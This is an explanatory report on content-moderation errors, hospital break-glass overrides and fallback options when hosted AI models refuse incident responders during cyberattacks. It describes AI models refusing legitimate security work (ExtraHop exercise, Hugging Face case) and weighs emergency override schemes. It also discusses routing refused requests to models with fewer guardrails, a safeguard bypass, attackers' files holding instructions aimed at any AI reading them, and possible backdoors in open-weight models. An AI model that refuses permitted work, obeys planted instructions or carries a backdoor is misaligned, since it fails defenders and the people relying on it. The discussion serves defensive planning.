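Removals rose by 87% on these figures, although YouTube says they more than doubled. WARC, a marketing research company, estimated that the first-quarter total was about two million below normal. Compared with a normal quarter, the rise was closer to 40%.

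The appeals are better evidence that the filter became less accurate. Half of them succeeded, up from about a quarter before. If YouTube had removed more videos with the same accuracy, the number of appeals would have risen, but the share that succeeded should have stayed about the same.

The total number of wrongful removals is unknown. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, but the share wrongly removed was probably far higher, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. If half of all removals were wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would be 5.7 million. That is almost certainly too high, since people whose videos clearly broke the rules have little reason to appeal. After interviewing YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, the *Financial Times* reported that "a significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, as quoted in *Filtering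 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

YouTube tried to limit the damage by assigning extra staff to appeals and mostly withholding strikes, penalties that can lead to users losing their channels, for removals that no person had reviewed. Withholding strikes protected users from the filter's mistakes, but it may also have hidden some of them, because uploaders have less reason to appeal a removal that carries no penalty. By September, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers, according to Tubefilter (2020).

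### Errors in both directions at Facebook

Losing reviewers had a more mixed effect at Facebook and Instagram. The table shows how many items the two platforms acted on, usually by removing them. Most of the figures come from the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). The earliest Instagram figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

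| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury on Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.48 million | 1.0 million |

Guy Rosen, who ran content moderation at Facebook, attributes the rise in hate speech removals to automation that covered more languages. The company relied much more on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation, and to help improve the software that finds copies of them, so with fewer reviewers it acted on fewer of these posts. The number of harmful posts about suicide is unlikely to have dropped by four-fifths and then returned to its old level within six months, so Instagram probably missed a great many.

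The same comparison is less clear for Facebook itself. Its actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers went home only two weeks before the end of March, so most of the first drop must have had another cause.

The loss of reviewers also disabled Facebook's usual ways of noticing its mistakes. Facebook could not always offer appeals, and Gizmodo found that appeals had fallen to near zero in every category. Users could record that they disagreed, but Facebook had warned them that it probably wouldn't review the post again. It also stopped estimating how much violent and sexual material users were seeing. The filters would have appeared to improve if judged by the number of successful appeals.

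Some mistakes that month had nothing to do with the missing reviewers. On 17 March, the day Facebook told contract reviewers to stay away from the office, its software was marking genuine posts as spam. The blog post *Coronavirus* (2020) quotes Rosen's explanation that this was a bug in an anti-spam system, unrelated to the change in staffing. Facebook had an interest in saying so, but it would be surprising if losing reviewers only hours earlier had made the filter fail so suddenly.

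### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

In 2023 Meta changed the filters themselves. Hateful comments surged on Instagram after the Hamas attack of 7 October. Meta tightened its filters across the region and then again in the Palestinian territories alone, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023), a *Wall Street Journal* report based partly on internal documents.

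US Senator Elizabeth Warren set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hides a comment as hateful only if its system is 80% certain that the comment breaks the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

These numbers imply a large change in how Meta weighed the two kinds of error. Suppose that the system's scores are accurate probabilities. If hiding a harmless comment does harm W and leaving up a hateful one does harm M, then Meta should hide a comment with probability p of being hateful when

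p × M > (1 − p) × W.

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so W/M = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 80% therefore implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving up a hateful one. At 40% it is two-thirds as bad, and at 25% a third as bad. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% in the Palestinian territories thus cut the relative weight on wrongly hiding a comment by a factor of 12.

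Meta probably didn't choose its thresholds this way. Its spokesperson told the newspaper that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to match results in other regions, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. But giving readers similar results can mean treating commenters unequally. A harmless Palestinian comment that scored 30% would disappear, while an Israeli comment with the same score would stay up.

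The scores may not have been accurate probabilities either. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. If the classifier often gave low scores to hateful comments in that dialect, Meta would have had to lower the threshold to catch them. Training the classifier on more of the dialect might have made the lower threshold unnecessary.

Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing whole posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language. The change covered its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The Board gives no percentages for posts, so the figures of 80%, 40% and 25% apply only to comments. Meta called the measures temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by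 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack.

Nobody has published a count of the wrongful removals this caused. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, received more than 1,400 complaints of unjustified moderation after 7 October, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. People were also posting much more about the conflict and had more reason to complain, so the increase doesn't measure how much less accurate the filters had become.

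### The Al-Shifa and hostage videos

On 19 December 2023 the Board published its first two expedited decisions, each of which overturned Meta's original decision to remove a video. PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* reported that the Board decided them in 12 days instead of the usual 90.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs outside a medical setting. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether any organs were visible. It added that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

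The lower threshold may not have caused this removal. Meta's software rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so they might well have removed it in September, before the war. The Board says only that the lower threshold may have made the problem worse. The video closely resembled forbidden material because it recorded violence, much as Hugging Face's log resembled an attack because it recorded one. The war made videos of violence far more common.

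The appeal was also a poor safeguard. A classifier score decided both the first check and the appeal, and no person looked at the video at either stage. In nuclear engineering terms, the beta factor was close to 1, because a mistake that produced a high score at the first check would usually produce one on appeal. Meta's software also seemed unable to put a warning screen on a graphic video when the caption condemned the violence. The Board doubted that the software could even send such a video to a human reviewer.

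The removal reviewed in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) had a different cause. The video showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's rules banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack if it showed identifiable victims, even when users shared it to condemn the attack. Meta had put a copy of the video in a matching bank, which its software uses to find and remove other copies automatically. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference, because the software did what Meta intended.

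But hostages' families soon began using the footage to campaign for their relatives' release, and the woman's family used this video. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow such videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review, because it was unsure it had enough reviewers to do more. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. Even then, the exception applied only to new posts, so Meta restored the video in this case, posted in mid-October, only after the Board had picked it for review.

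A matching bank is a coupling factor because one decision applies to every copy. It can spread a correction just as widely. After restoring the Al-Shifa video, Meta added it to another bank so that identical videos would stay up with a warning.

Meta welcomed both rulings but did little in response. In *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta notes that it had already restored the video and would take no further action. The Board had also objected that Meta was still not recommending the restored videos to adults. Meta acknowledged the disagreement and said there would be no further updates because the Board had made no formal recommendations.

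### The case for removing too much

The companies argued that in an emergency it was better to remove too much than too little. Mohan told the *Financial Times* that because machines were less precise than people, YouTube chose to err on the side of protecting users. He also pointed to the speed of automated removal. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Fast removal is useful when the filter is right, but it also means hardly anyone saw many of the videos YouTube removed by mistake.

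Meta had stronger grounds for acting quickly in October 2023. Hamas and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, were broadcasting videos of hostages, and many people feared that they would broadcast executions next. Meta could restore a post it had removed by mistake, but it couldn't reverse the harm of people watching an execution. Meta was also under political pressure. Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content* describes a warning from the European Union that Meta and other companies were responsible for a surge of illegal content.

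Loosening filters can also do harm. Meta scaled back automated enforcement in 2025. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* relays a report that one kind of hateful comment then rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Meta rejects a similar claim about antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

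The Board accepted much of the companies' argument. It agreed that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions and found Meta's first ban on hostage videos reasonable. But it said companies should not err towards removing graphic videos that document possible war crimes, partly because people nearby may need the information to stay safe. Reporters had limited access to Gaza, so videos from residents were especially valuable. The Board also noted that by November, when the Al-Shifa video appeared, Meta no longer faced terrorists broadcasting their atrocities as they had on 7 October. This weakened the main reason for the stricter thresholds, but Meta kept them in place.

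The argument that mistakes are reversible also depends on how quickly someone reverses them. A hostage's family may lose little if a video disappears for an hour, but a great deal if it disappears for the month in which they are seeking public attention.

### Publication and assistance

AI providers publish no equivalent of YouTube's appeal figures. YouTube users appealed 325,000 moderation decisions in one quarter, which gave the company a rough measure of its mistakes. When an AI model refuses a legitimate request, the user will usually rephrase it or go elsewhere, and the provider may never learn that the request was legitimate.

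The harms also differ. A harmful video that a moderation filter misses can reach millions of people, whereas an AI model's answer goes first to the person who asked, and the danger lies in what that person does with it. When a platform removes a video by mistake, the owner still has the file and the platform can restore the video later. An incident responder who gets a refusal has no analysis to restore, but can try another model within minutes. Error rates at YouTube or Meta therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI service will refuse requests in a crisis, or to decide how cautious the service should be.

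Losing reviewers would also affect an AI service differently, because its classifiers block requests in seconds without waiting for a person. Sending staff home would not immediately change what the classifiers block, but it could delay decisions on applications for verified access and appeals against suspended accounts, if people handle those. A provider could prepare by letting some of those staff work securely from home before an emergency forces it to.

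Deliberate tightening applies more directly to AI refusals, because an AI provider can also change a threshold overnight. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards after the Amazon bypass, but no provider is known to have tightened safeguards because an emergency had begun. If one did, a security team's test results from the week before might no longer hold.

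## Emergency override of access controls in hospitals and IT systems

Hospitals relax access controls on patient records in an emergency, whereas Meta made its filters stricter when war began in October 2023. With an emergency override, often called break-glass access, a doctor whose login doesn't normally open an unconscious patient's record can declare an emergency, read the record at once and justify doing so afterwards. The verified-access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI use the reverse order, checking people before helping them.

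Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that hospitals accept the risk of emergency overrides because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and because, in a crisis, having the information matters more than keeping it private. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), relays Rostad's comparison with other safety-critical systems, such as those of banks and nuclear plants. When it is unclear whether to grant access, most of those systems deny it, while hospital systems allow it.

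The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (2009) requires American hospitals and other holders of electronic health records to establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The current version, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, still lists this as required. The rule doesn't specify a method, so an override button could satisfy it, as presumably could a plan for reaching records during a power cut. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, without which nobody could tell afterwards who had used an override.

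### An override at a hospital in Porto

Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *From Legislation to Practice*, describe an override at Hospital S. João, the second-largest hospital in Portugal. A law on genetic information required extra protection for some reports, and the hospital allowed only 11 doctors to open them normally. For any other doctor, the system works like this:

1. The doctor asks for a report, and the system checks the login and sees that the report contains genetic information.
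2. A warning tells the doctor that access is not authorised and that going ahead will have consequences.
3. The doctor turns back, or picks a reason from a list or types one.
4. The system shows the report immediately.
5. The system logs the time, the session, the report, the doctor's decision and the reason. It also logs doctors who turn back.
6. Each week the system emails a summary to the doctors' superiors, who can demand an explanation or take disciplinary action.

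Many systems also limit how long emergency access lasts, so that records don't stay open permanently. The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs Australia's national store of health summaries, My Health Record, says emergency access there lasts at most five days. The Norwegian system that Hystad studied gives one day of access by default, though users can change this.

In the first 15 weeks at Porto, doctors outside the authorised group of 11 tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They went ahead 208 times and stopped at the warning 177 times. Farinha and colleagues conclude that the warning filters out people who don't need the report. It probably does, but the log doesn't show whether a doctor who stopped was just curious or needed the report and feared the consequences. The most common reason for going ahead was urgency, given half the time. Another 18% of the reasons were that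 the doctor should be in the authorised group, which is an objection to the access rule, not a claim of emergency.

Fear of review deters some people who have good reasons for access. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys of hospital staff. In one, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the access would be logged. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way.

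### How often staff use overrides

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports on what appears to be the same study that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through an override, and that about 45% of users had used one.

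Hystad reports more detailed figures from Rostad's 2009 thesis. In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used a routine override 54,096 times, for 17% of all the records they opened. This override is meant for legitimate work that the normal rules don't cover. Staff used the separate emergency override 67 times, or about once for every 800 routine overrides.

Hystad found a similar pattern in newer data from Sørlandet Hospital. In August and September 2013, staff used overrides 33,577 times and marked only 180 of them as emergencies. Most of the overrides were for predictable office work. The most common reasons were internal checks and quality assurance (10,031), questions from someone else treating the patient (6,733), follow-up work (4,844), and requests for documents from public bodies, lawyers and insurers (4,375). Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each and senior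 doctors about eight.

Nobody can review that many overrides properly. If each took five minutes to check, two months of overrides would take about 2,800 hours, or the full-time work of eight people. Checking only the 180 emergencies would take 15 hours. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, another Norwegian thesis, simulated the problem and found that a complete check was not feasible at a large hospital. Even checking a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

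The log entries may also contain little to check. In 2014, Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) tested the record systems of four hospital trusts. The resulting report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, found that the systems accepted any word or character as a reason for access. None of the trusts systematically searched its logs for snooping, and they made their few checks mostly at patients' request. At two trusts, staff had borrowed each other's logins, so the log could name the wrong person.

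Software can help detect improper access, but it is hard to know how much it misses. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program looked for unusual patterns in 7.3 million record openings. It gave 150 an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to managers, according to Hystad. In the surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. The surveys counted people and the program counted openings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 29 cases still seems low.

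Heavy use of overrides suggests that the normal rules are too tight, because staff need an exception to do everyday work. Rostad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons in the log as a starting point for better rules, although the log was nearly useless for finding employees who misused their access. Better rules are hard to write. Sørlandet introduced a system in 2012 that tied access to decisions about a patient's treatment, but a year later its staff were still using about 16,800 overrides a month. The Auditor General also found that normal access was too broad, since many employees could open records they had no need to see. The rules were both too strict and too lax, like the refusal layers that Linder and colleagues tested.

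Rare use doesn't guarantee review either. Australian health workers used My Health Record's emergency access 6,557 times in 2022, about a fifth of what one Norwegian hospital trust recorded in two months. Most patients put no restrictions on their records, so there is usually nothing to override. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies whose staff had used the function that year. Its report, *My Health Record Emergency Access*, says that 65% of those who answered the question thought none of their staff had used it, and that fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Over 63% gave no reason that met the legal test of a serious threat, though this seems to include many who believed they never used the function.

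The central operator gets an automatic notice of every use, but in 2019 the Australian National Audit Office concluded that the operator couldn't be sure every emergency access had respected patients' privacy. According to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*, the audit found that only 8.2% of uses were as intended.

### Emergency administrator accounts

Companies need an override for their login systems too, because a fault there can lock out the people who would repair it. Microsoft advises organisations that use Entra ID, its login system, to keep at least two emergency accounts with full administrator powers. The accounts should still work in several situations:

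- The organisation's own identity provider, which normally confirms logins, goes down.
- The mobile network fails, so administrators can't receive the calls or texts that confirm who they are.
- The last person with full powers leaves, and someone deletes or disables that person's account.
- Every administrator needs approval to activate their powers, but nobody with active powers is left to approve them.

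Emergency accounts skip some of the usual controls so that they still work during these failures. Microsoft tells organisations to exempt them from any policy that could block a login, to keep their privileges permanently active, and to make sure their credentials never expire. By contrast, the keys that Anthropic allows for Defense Access last at most seven days. The emergency accounts still need strong protection, such as a physical security key, but it should differ from the kind administrators normally use.

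The organisation keeps the keys in fireproof safes in separate places. It tests the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without tests, an organisation may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired or the alerts don't work.

These are the nuclear engineers' defences on a small scale. Two accounts provide redundancy, a different login method provides diversity, and separate safes provide separation. If staff need a device to confirm the login, Microsoft says the device should have two network paths without a "common failure mode". Both accounts still depend on Entra ID, so they would not help if that service failed.

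Review is practical for these emergency accounts because staff almost never use them. Every login sends an alert, and a team then decides whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Two accounts, each tested four times a year, should produce eight alerts, so a ninth would stand out. By contrast, Sørlandet's staff produced about 550 overrides a day. In Norway's health-sector code, *Fact sheet 14 Access control* similarly tells hospitals to follow up each emergency override as a departure from the rules. A hospital region could follow up 67 overrides a month, but not 54,096.

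### Whether an AI provider could offer an override

An AI provider could copy much of this. A customer that had already proved its identity could report that it was under attack and face fewer refusals for 24 hours, while the provider's staff received an alert and began reviewing its requests. A provider that retains data could review this use more thoroughly than a hospital can, because it could read every request and answer, while a hospital's log shows only which record someone opened and the reason they gave.

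However, the reviewers could fall behind when they were most needed. If attackers began exploiting a new flaw in widely used software, 2,000 customers might declare an emergency on the same day. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. The same attack would create the need for the override and overwhelm the reviewers, which would be another common-cause failure.

A more basic problem is the harm a successful liar could do. Hospitals can't fully undo misuse, since an employee who looks up a diagnosis will still know it afterward. But each misuse usually exposes one patient, and the hospital can trace the employee and dismiss or report them. Someone who gets a working exploit from an AI model can use it on thousands of systems and share it with others, even after their account is closed. If they used a stolen account, the log will identify the account's owner instead of the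 attacker.

Attackers can also stage an emergency by breaking into their own server and submitting the log. Confirming that an attack is real won't always expose the attacker. Suppose an intruder in a hospital's network steals its AI key and declares an emergency in the hospital's name. If a reviewer phones to ask whether the hospital is under attack, the hospital will say yes. The reviewer needs to call a number agreed on in advance and ask whether the hospital sent the request.

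Whether an override is worth the risk depends on the request. Let q be the share of override requests that come from attackers, B the benefit of answering a defender at once, and H the harm of answering an attacker, beyond what the attacker could do with other tools. If review prevents a fraction r of that harm, the override does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × B > q × (1 − r) × H.

Suppose one request in 100 comes from an attacker. For an explanation of malware, which open-weight models can also give, H might be only ten times B, and the override would be worthwhile even if review prevented none of the harm. For a new exploit, H might be 10,000 times B, and review would have to prevent about 99% of the harm. The share of attackers would probably grow, since attackers would try the override after the normal safeguards refused them.

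Quick review afterwards can interrupt an attack that takes hundreds of requests, but it can't prevent harm from a single dangerous answer. By this reasoning, reviewing afterwards is enough for only some requests.

| Request during an emergency | Is review afterwards enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain malware or an attack log | Yes, for a customer the provider can identify | Attackers can get similar help elsewhere |
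| Find flaws in the customer's own source code | Usually | Some models already do this for everyone |
| Advise on treating a poisoned patient | Yes | Delay could kill, and the answer mainly helps the patient |
| Write a working exploit to test a repair | No | The exploit may work on every unrepaired system |
| Build tools for attacking power grids | No | One use could harm many people |
| Grow or alter a dangerous pathogen | No | Nobody can recall the method or reliably contain an outbreak |

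The first row of the table covers what Hugging Face needed in July 2026. An override might have let Hugging Face use Claude that day, without waiting for approval or setting up another model. For requests that need more than later review, someone has to check the user and the purpose before the model answers. A laboratory that expects to handle dangerous pathogens in an outbreak would therefore have to arrange access beforehand, because a provider could not safely give that access to anyone who declared an emergency.

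## Comparing the cases: fallbacks for defenders and for providers

An emergency override is one way to keep working when a control gets in the way, and the cases so far show several others.

| Case | Root cause | Coupling factor | What failed together | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Fire | Cables in one room | Both sets of safety equipment | A pump outside the emergency system |
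| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Tsunami | Seawater cooling and low-lying switchboards | 11 of 12 available generators | An air-cooled generator with a dry switchboard |
| YouTube and Facebook, 2020 | Pandemic office closures | Review work tied to an office | Human review and the correction of filters' mistakes | The filters, with more errors |
| Al-Shifa video, 2023 | A classifier's wrong score | The same kind of score at both stages | The first check and the appeal | The Oversight Board |
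| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file | A shared network provider | ChatGPT, Claude's website and Cloudflare's own login page | Sessions that were already open |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A hidden software bug | Older routing software | Sites that also used a standard set of rules | Sites on the newer software |
| Export order, June 2026 | A government order | A shared supplier | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's older models |
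| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A policy on live attack material | A shared supplier | Claude Opus and Claude Fable | GLM-5.2 on the team's own machines |

In most of these cases, whatever kept working did not share the coupling factor. Anthropic's older models are an exception, because they had the same maker as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and stayed online only because the order did not name them. The operators at Browns Ferry and the responders at Hugging Face had to use equipment that nobody had set aside as a fallback. A team that chooses its fallback in advance can check what the fallback still shares with the first choice.

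### A second hosted model and verified access

An account with a second AI company is the quickest fallback to arrange, and security vendors have started to design their products around it. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July 2026. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The alliance has proposed a design that keeps a team's data and rules separate from the AI model, so the team can replace the model without rebuilding everything else.

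A lab exercise at ExtraHop, a company that sells threat detection, shows the limits of this approach. Its engineers asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers were exploiting a flaw in Windows. Many models refused, and one major model refused however the engineers worded the request. The models differed in what they refused, so a second one would often have helped, but TechTarget gives no counts. The earlier studies of overlap found that the benefit depends heavily on the subject and on which two models the team pairs.

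A second company was useful during the export order of June 2026. On 22 June, ten days after Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A team with approval at both companies could have moved its work to OpenAI. But both companies are subject to the same government, and they may depend on the same network provider and customer login system.

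Verified access deals with the refusals themselves, so a team that gets it in advance may not need to switch models. But the team then depends on an approval, an account and a login. OpenAI also tells customers not to enable Daybreak for third-party access, so an approved hospital couldn't lend its access to a neighbour under attack.

### Running a model on one's own machines

A self-hosted open-weight model needs no outside approval or internet connection, but the organisation has to do the work that a provider would otherwise do, starting with the hardware. Cisco Talos warns that buying GPUs, the chips that run large models, can be expensive and take months.

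The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes up. A model with 700 billion parameters needs about 1,400 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 350 at 4 bits. Reducing the number of bits is called quantisation, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Hugging Face used a quantised GLM-5.2, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, so at least one quantised model has been good enough for a real investigation.

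Small organisations may not need a data centre to run a fallback model. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether defenders without a top-end server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four Sparks, small Nvidia desktop machines, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis. That is one commenter's opinion, and a machine that can hold a model may still run it too slowly. If each of Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions came to 500 tokens (short pieces of text), the log would contain 8.8 million tokens. A system that reads 1,000 tokens a second would read the log in about two and a half hours. At 100 tokens a second, it would need a full day, before writing any answers.

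An organisation can also rent the hardware. Talos names Baseten and Together AI among the companies that will run a customer's chosen model without adding their own refusals. It warns that dedicated machines are often scarce and that using shared ones can reintroduce guardrails. Renting also means sending the evidence to an outside company again and relying on its login and network.

The organisation also needs people who can operate the model. DeGrazia's course for investigators covers installing local models, building agents that use them and training them on the team's own data. Few hospitals employ anyone with those skills. If only one employee knows how to start the model, the fallback fails whenever that person can't be reached.

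Open-weight models are also somewhat weaker than the best hosted ones. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, puts them "only a few months behind" in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). A small average gap can still matter in a confusing investigation. Rob T. Lee of SANS describes the evidence at Hugging Face as polluted with the agents' monologues and the stray test code. A weaker model might treat that material as fact and report damage that never happened, or dismiss real damage as more test code. The team needs to check important findings against the original log, whichever model it uses.

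Keeping the work in-house protects the evidence, which often includes passwords and personal data. Hugging Face reports that no attacker data, and none of the credentials it referenced, left its environment. But the model's saved requests and answers also contain those credentials, so the team has to protect or delete those records.

Working in-house also increases the risk of misuse, because no provider is watching for abuse. An employee could use the model to prepare an attack, and an intruder who reached the server could use a capable model that refuses little. The organisation can reduce this risk by limiting who can log in and recording every request in a log that users can't edit. It should also prevent the model from changing live systems, since attackers' files can contain instructions aimed at any AI that reads them.

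#### Trust in the model's origin

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some officials and companies do not trust them. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) accepts that such a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone exploits later. Sherman still opposes a general ban, because it would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 and left it with only the American models that refused. He wants policymakers to compare models with tests designed by experienced defenders, including tests of how easily someone can hijack a model.

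The incident is good evidence that a ban would do some harm, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is free of backdoors. The damage a backdoor could do depends on the setup. On a machine with no internet connection, a model can't send stolen passwords to anyone, but it could still give wrong answers, perhaps by overlooking the tools of one group of hackers. If investigators suspect the government of the country where the model was made, they can run a sample of the evidence through a model from another country and compare the results.

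Keeping models from two countries also helps if a government bans one of them. The organisation would still have its copy of the banned model, but using it might be illegal.

#### A fallback on the compromised network

The Hugging Face case suggested that the biggest danger for a self-hosted model is that it may be on the network under attack. An intruder might encrypt it or quietly change its answers.

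Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, written for the law firm Allens, compares AI for incident response with backups and forensic tools, which an organisation prepares before it needs them. Companies already store some backups offline because attackers look for them. They can likewise keep a tested copy of the model, with its software and instructions, on a machine that normally stays disconnected. During an attack, staff would carry the evidence to that machine on a drive.

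Nobody uses a disconnected machine from day to day, so nobody notices when a disk fails or the software can no longer read the company's current log format. A model in daily use stays in working order but is exposed to the intruder. An organisation that can afford both could use one copy every day and start the offline copy once a month to check that it still works.

### A model shared by a whole sector

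Cisco Talos also proposes collective inference, which it describes as its most speculative option. Many industries already have groups that share information about threats. The members of such a group could jointly pay for and govern a model, so a small hospital would not need its own GPUs or specialists. The group would also know its members personally, which would make it better than a distant provider at telling a hospital from an impostor.

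Talos identifies two weaknesses. The members have to agree on what the model may do, and in an attack on the whole sector they would all need it at once. Suppose 40 hospitals share a system that can run five investigations at a time, and each has a 2% chance of needing it in any given week. If their emergencies were independent, more than five hospitals would need it in only about one week in 7,000. But a flaw in software they all use could let attackers into 20 of them on the same day. Each would get a quarter of the capacity it needed, and a six-hour analysis would take 24 hours.

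A shared system would be an attractive target, since one break-in could expose evidence from every member. Anyone who stole one member's login would also gain access to a model with few refusals, which they could misuse. The group could limit both risks by keeping each hospital's data separate and deleting it after the investigation.

Some shared access already exists. OpenAI has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals. MS-ISAC members still depend on OpenAI's policies and approval because OpenAI supplies the models. Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance of cloud, security and other companies on 27 July 2026, but *Open weights give defenders control, not automatic security* (2026) cautions that the alliance is not a finished security product.

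### Manual work

People can read logs without any model, and no policy change or export order can stop them, but it is slow. At 30 seconds per action, Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions would take about 147 hours to read, or six days for three people working eight-hour shifts. Tired people also miss things, and staff who have left the reading to AI for a year may be slower than they used to be.

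A team can shorten this work by preparing ordinary scripts that search for known signs of an attack, or by avoiding some of the analysis. It can replace all passwords and keys instead of working out which ones an intruder copied. It can also rebuild the servers from clean copies, as Hugging Face did, instead of deciding whether each suspicious file is hostile. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from unreliable evidence.

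Replacing everything interrupts normal work, though, and a hospital may not be able to shut down its servers for a day. It also doesn't reveal whose medical records the intruder took, which the hospital will need to know in order to warn those patients.

### Combining fallbacks that share a login

Most organisations will want more than one fallback, and a small shared part can then undo much of the benefit. Take a hospital that uses verified access first and a self-hosted model second, with invented numbers:

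- The hospital's login system fails in 10% of crises.
- When the login works, verified access refuses 10% of requests.
- The self-hosted model can do 80% of the tasks, including 80% of those that verified access refuses.

If every crisis involves the same number of requests, verified access alone leaves this share of them unserved:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%.

If the self-hosted model has its own login, it can take on 80% of those requests, which leaves

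0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

If it uses the hospital's ordinary login, it is also out of reach whenever that login fails. The share unserved is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.118, or 11.8%.

| | Share of crises | Unserved, separate login | Unserved, shared login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital login works | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Hospital login fails | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| All crises | 100% | 3.8% | 11.8% |

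With a shared login, buying a better model helps little. A model that could do 95% of the tasks would lower the figure only to about 10.5%, and even a perfect one could not lower it below 10%, a floor much like the one in the beta-factor formula. The weaker model with a separate login does far better, and a separate login costs almost nothing.

The result also depends on which tasks the self-hosted model can do. If verified access tends to refuse the hardest requests, and the self-hosted model can do only half of those, the figures rise to 6.5% with a separate login and 14.5% with a shared one.

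Software can create a similar dependency. Talos suggests a gateway, a program that detects refusals and passes the refused requests to a smaller model under the team's control. This saves time, but access to both models now depends on the gateway, which may crash or fail to detect a refusal. Staff should therefore be able to reach the smaller model directly.

### Drills with evidence from past incidents

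A team can find many of these problems by replaying an old incident. Bloch suggests that company boards ask, "Could we use AI effectively during a cyber incident?" Such a drill helps them answer without relying only on the vendor's assurances.

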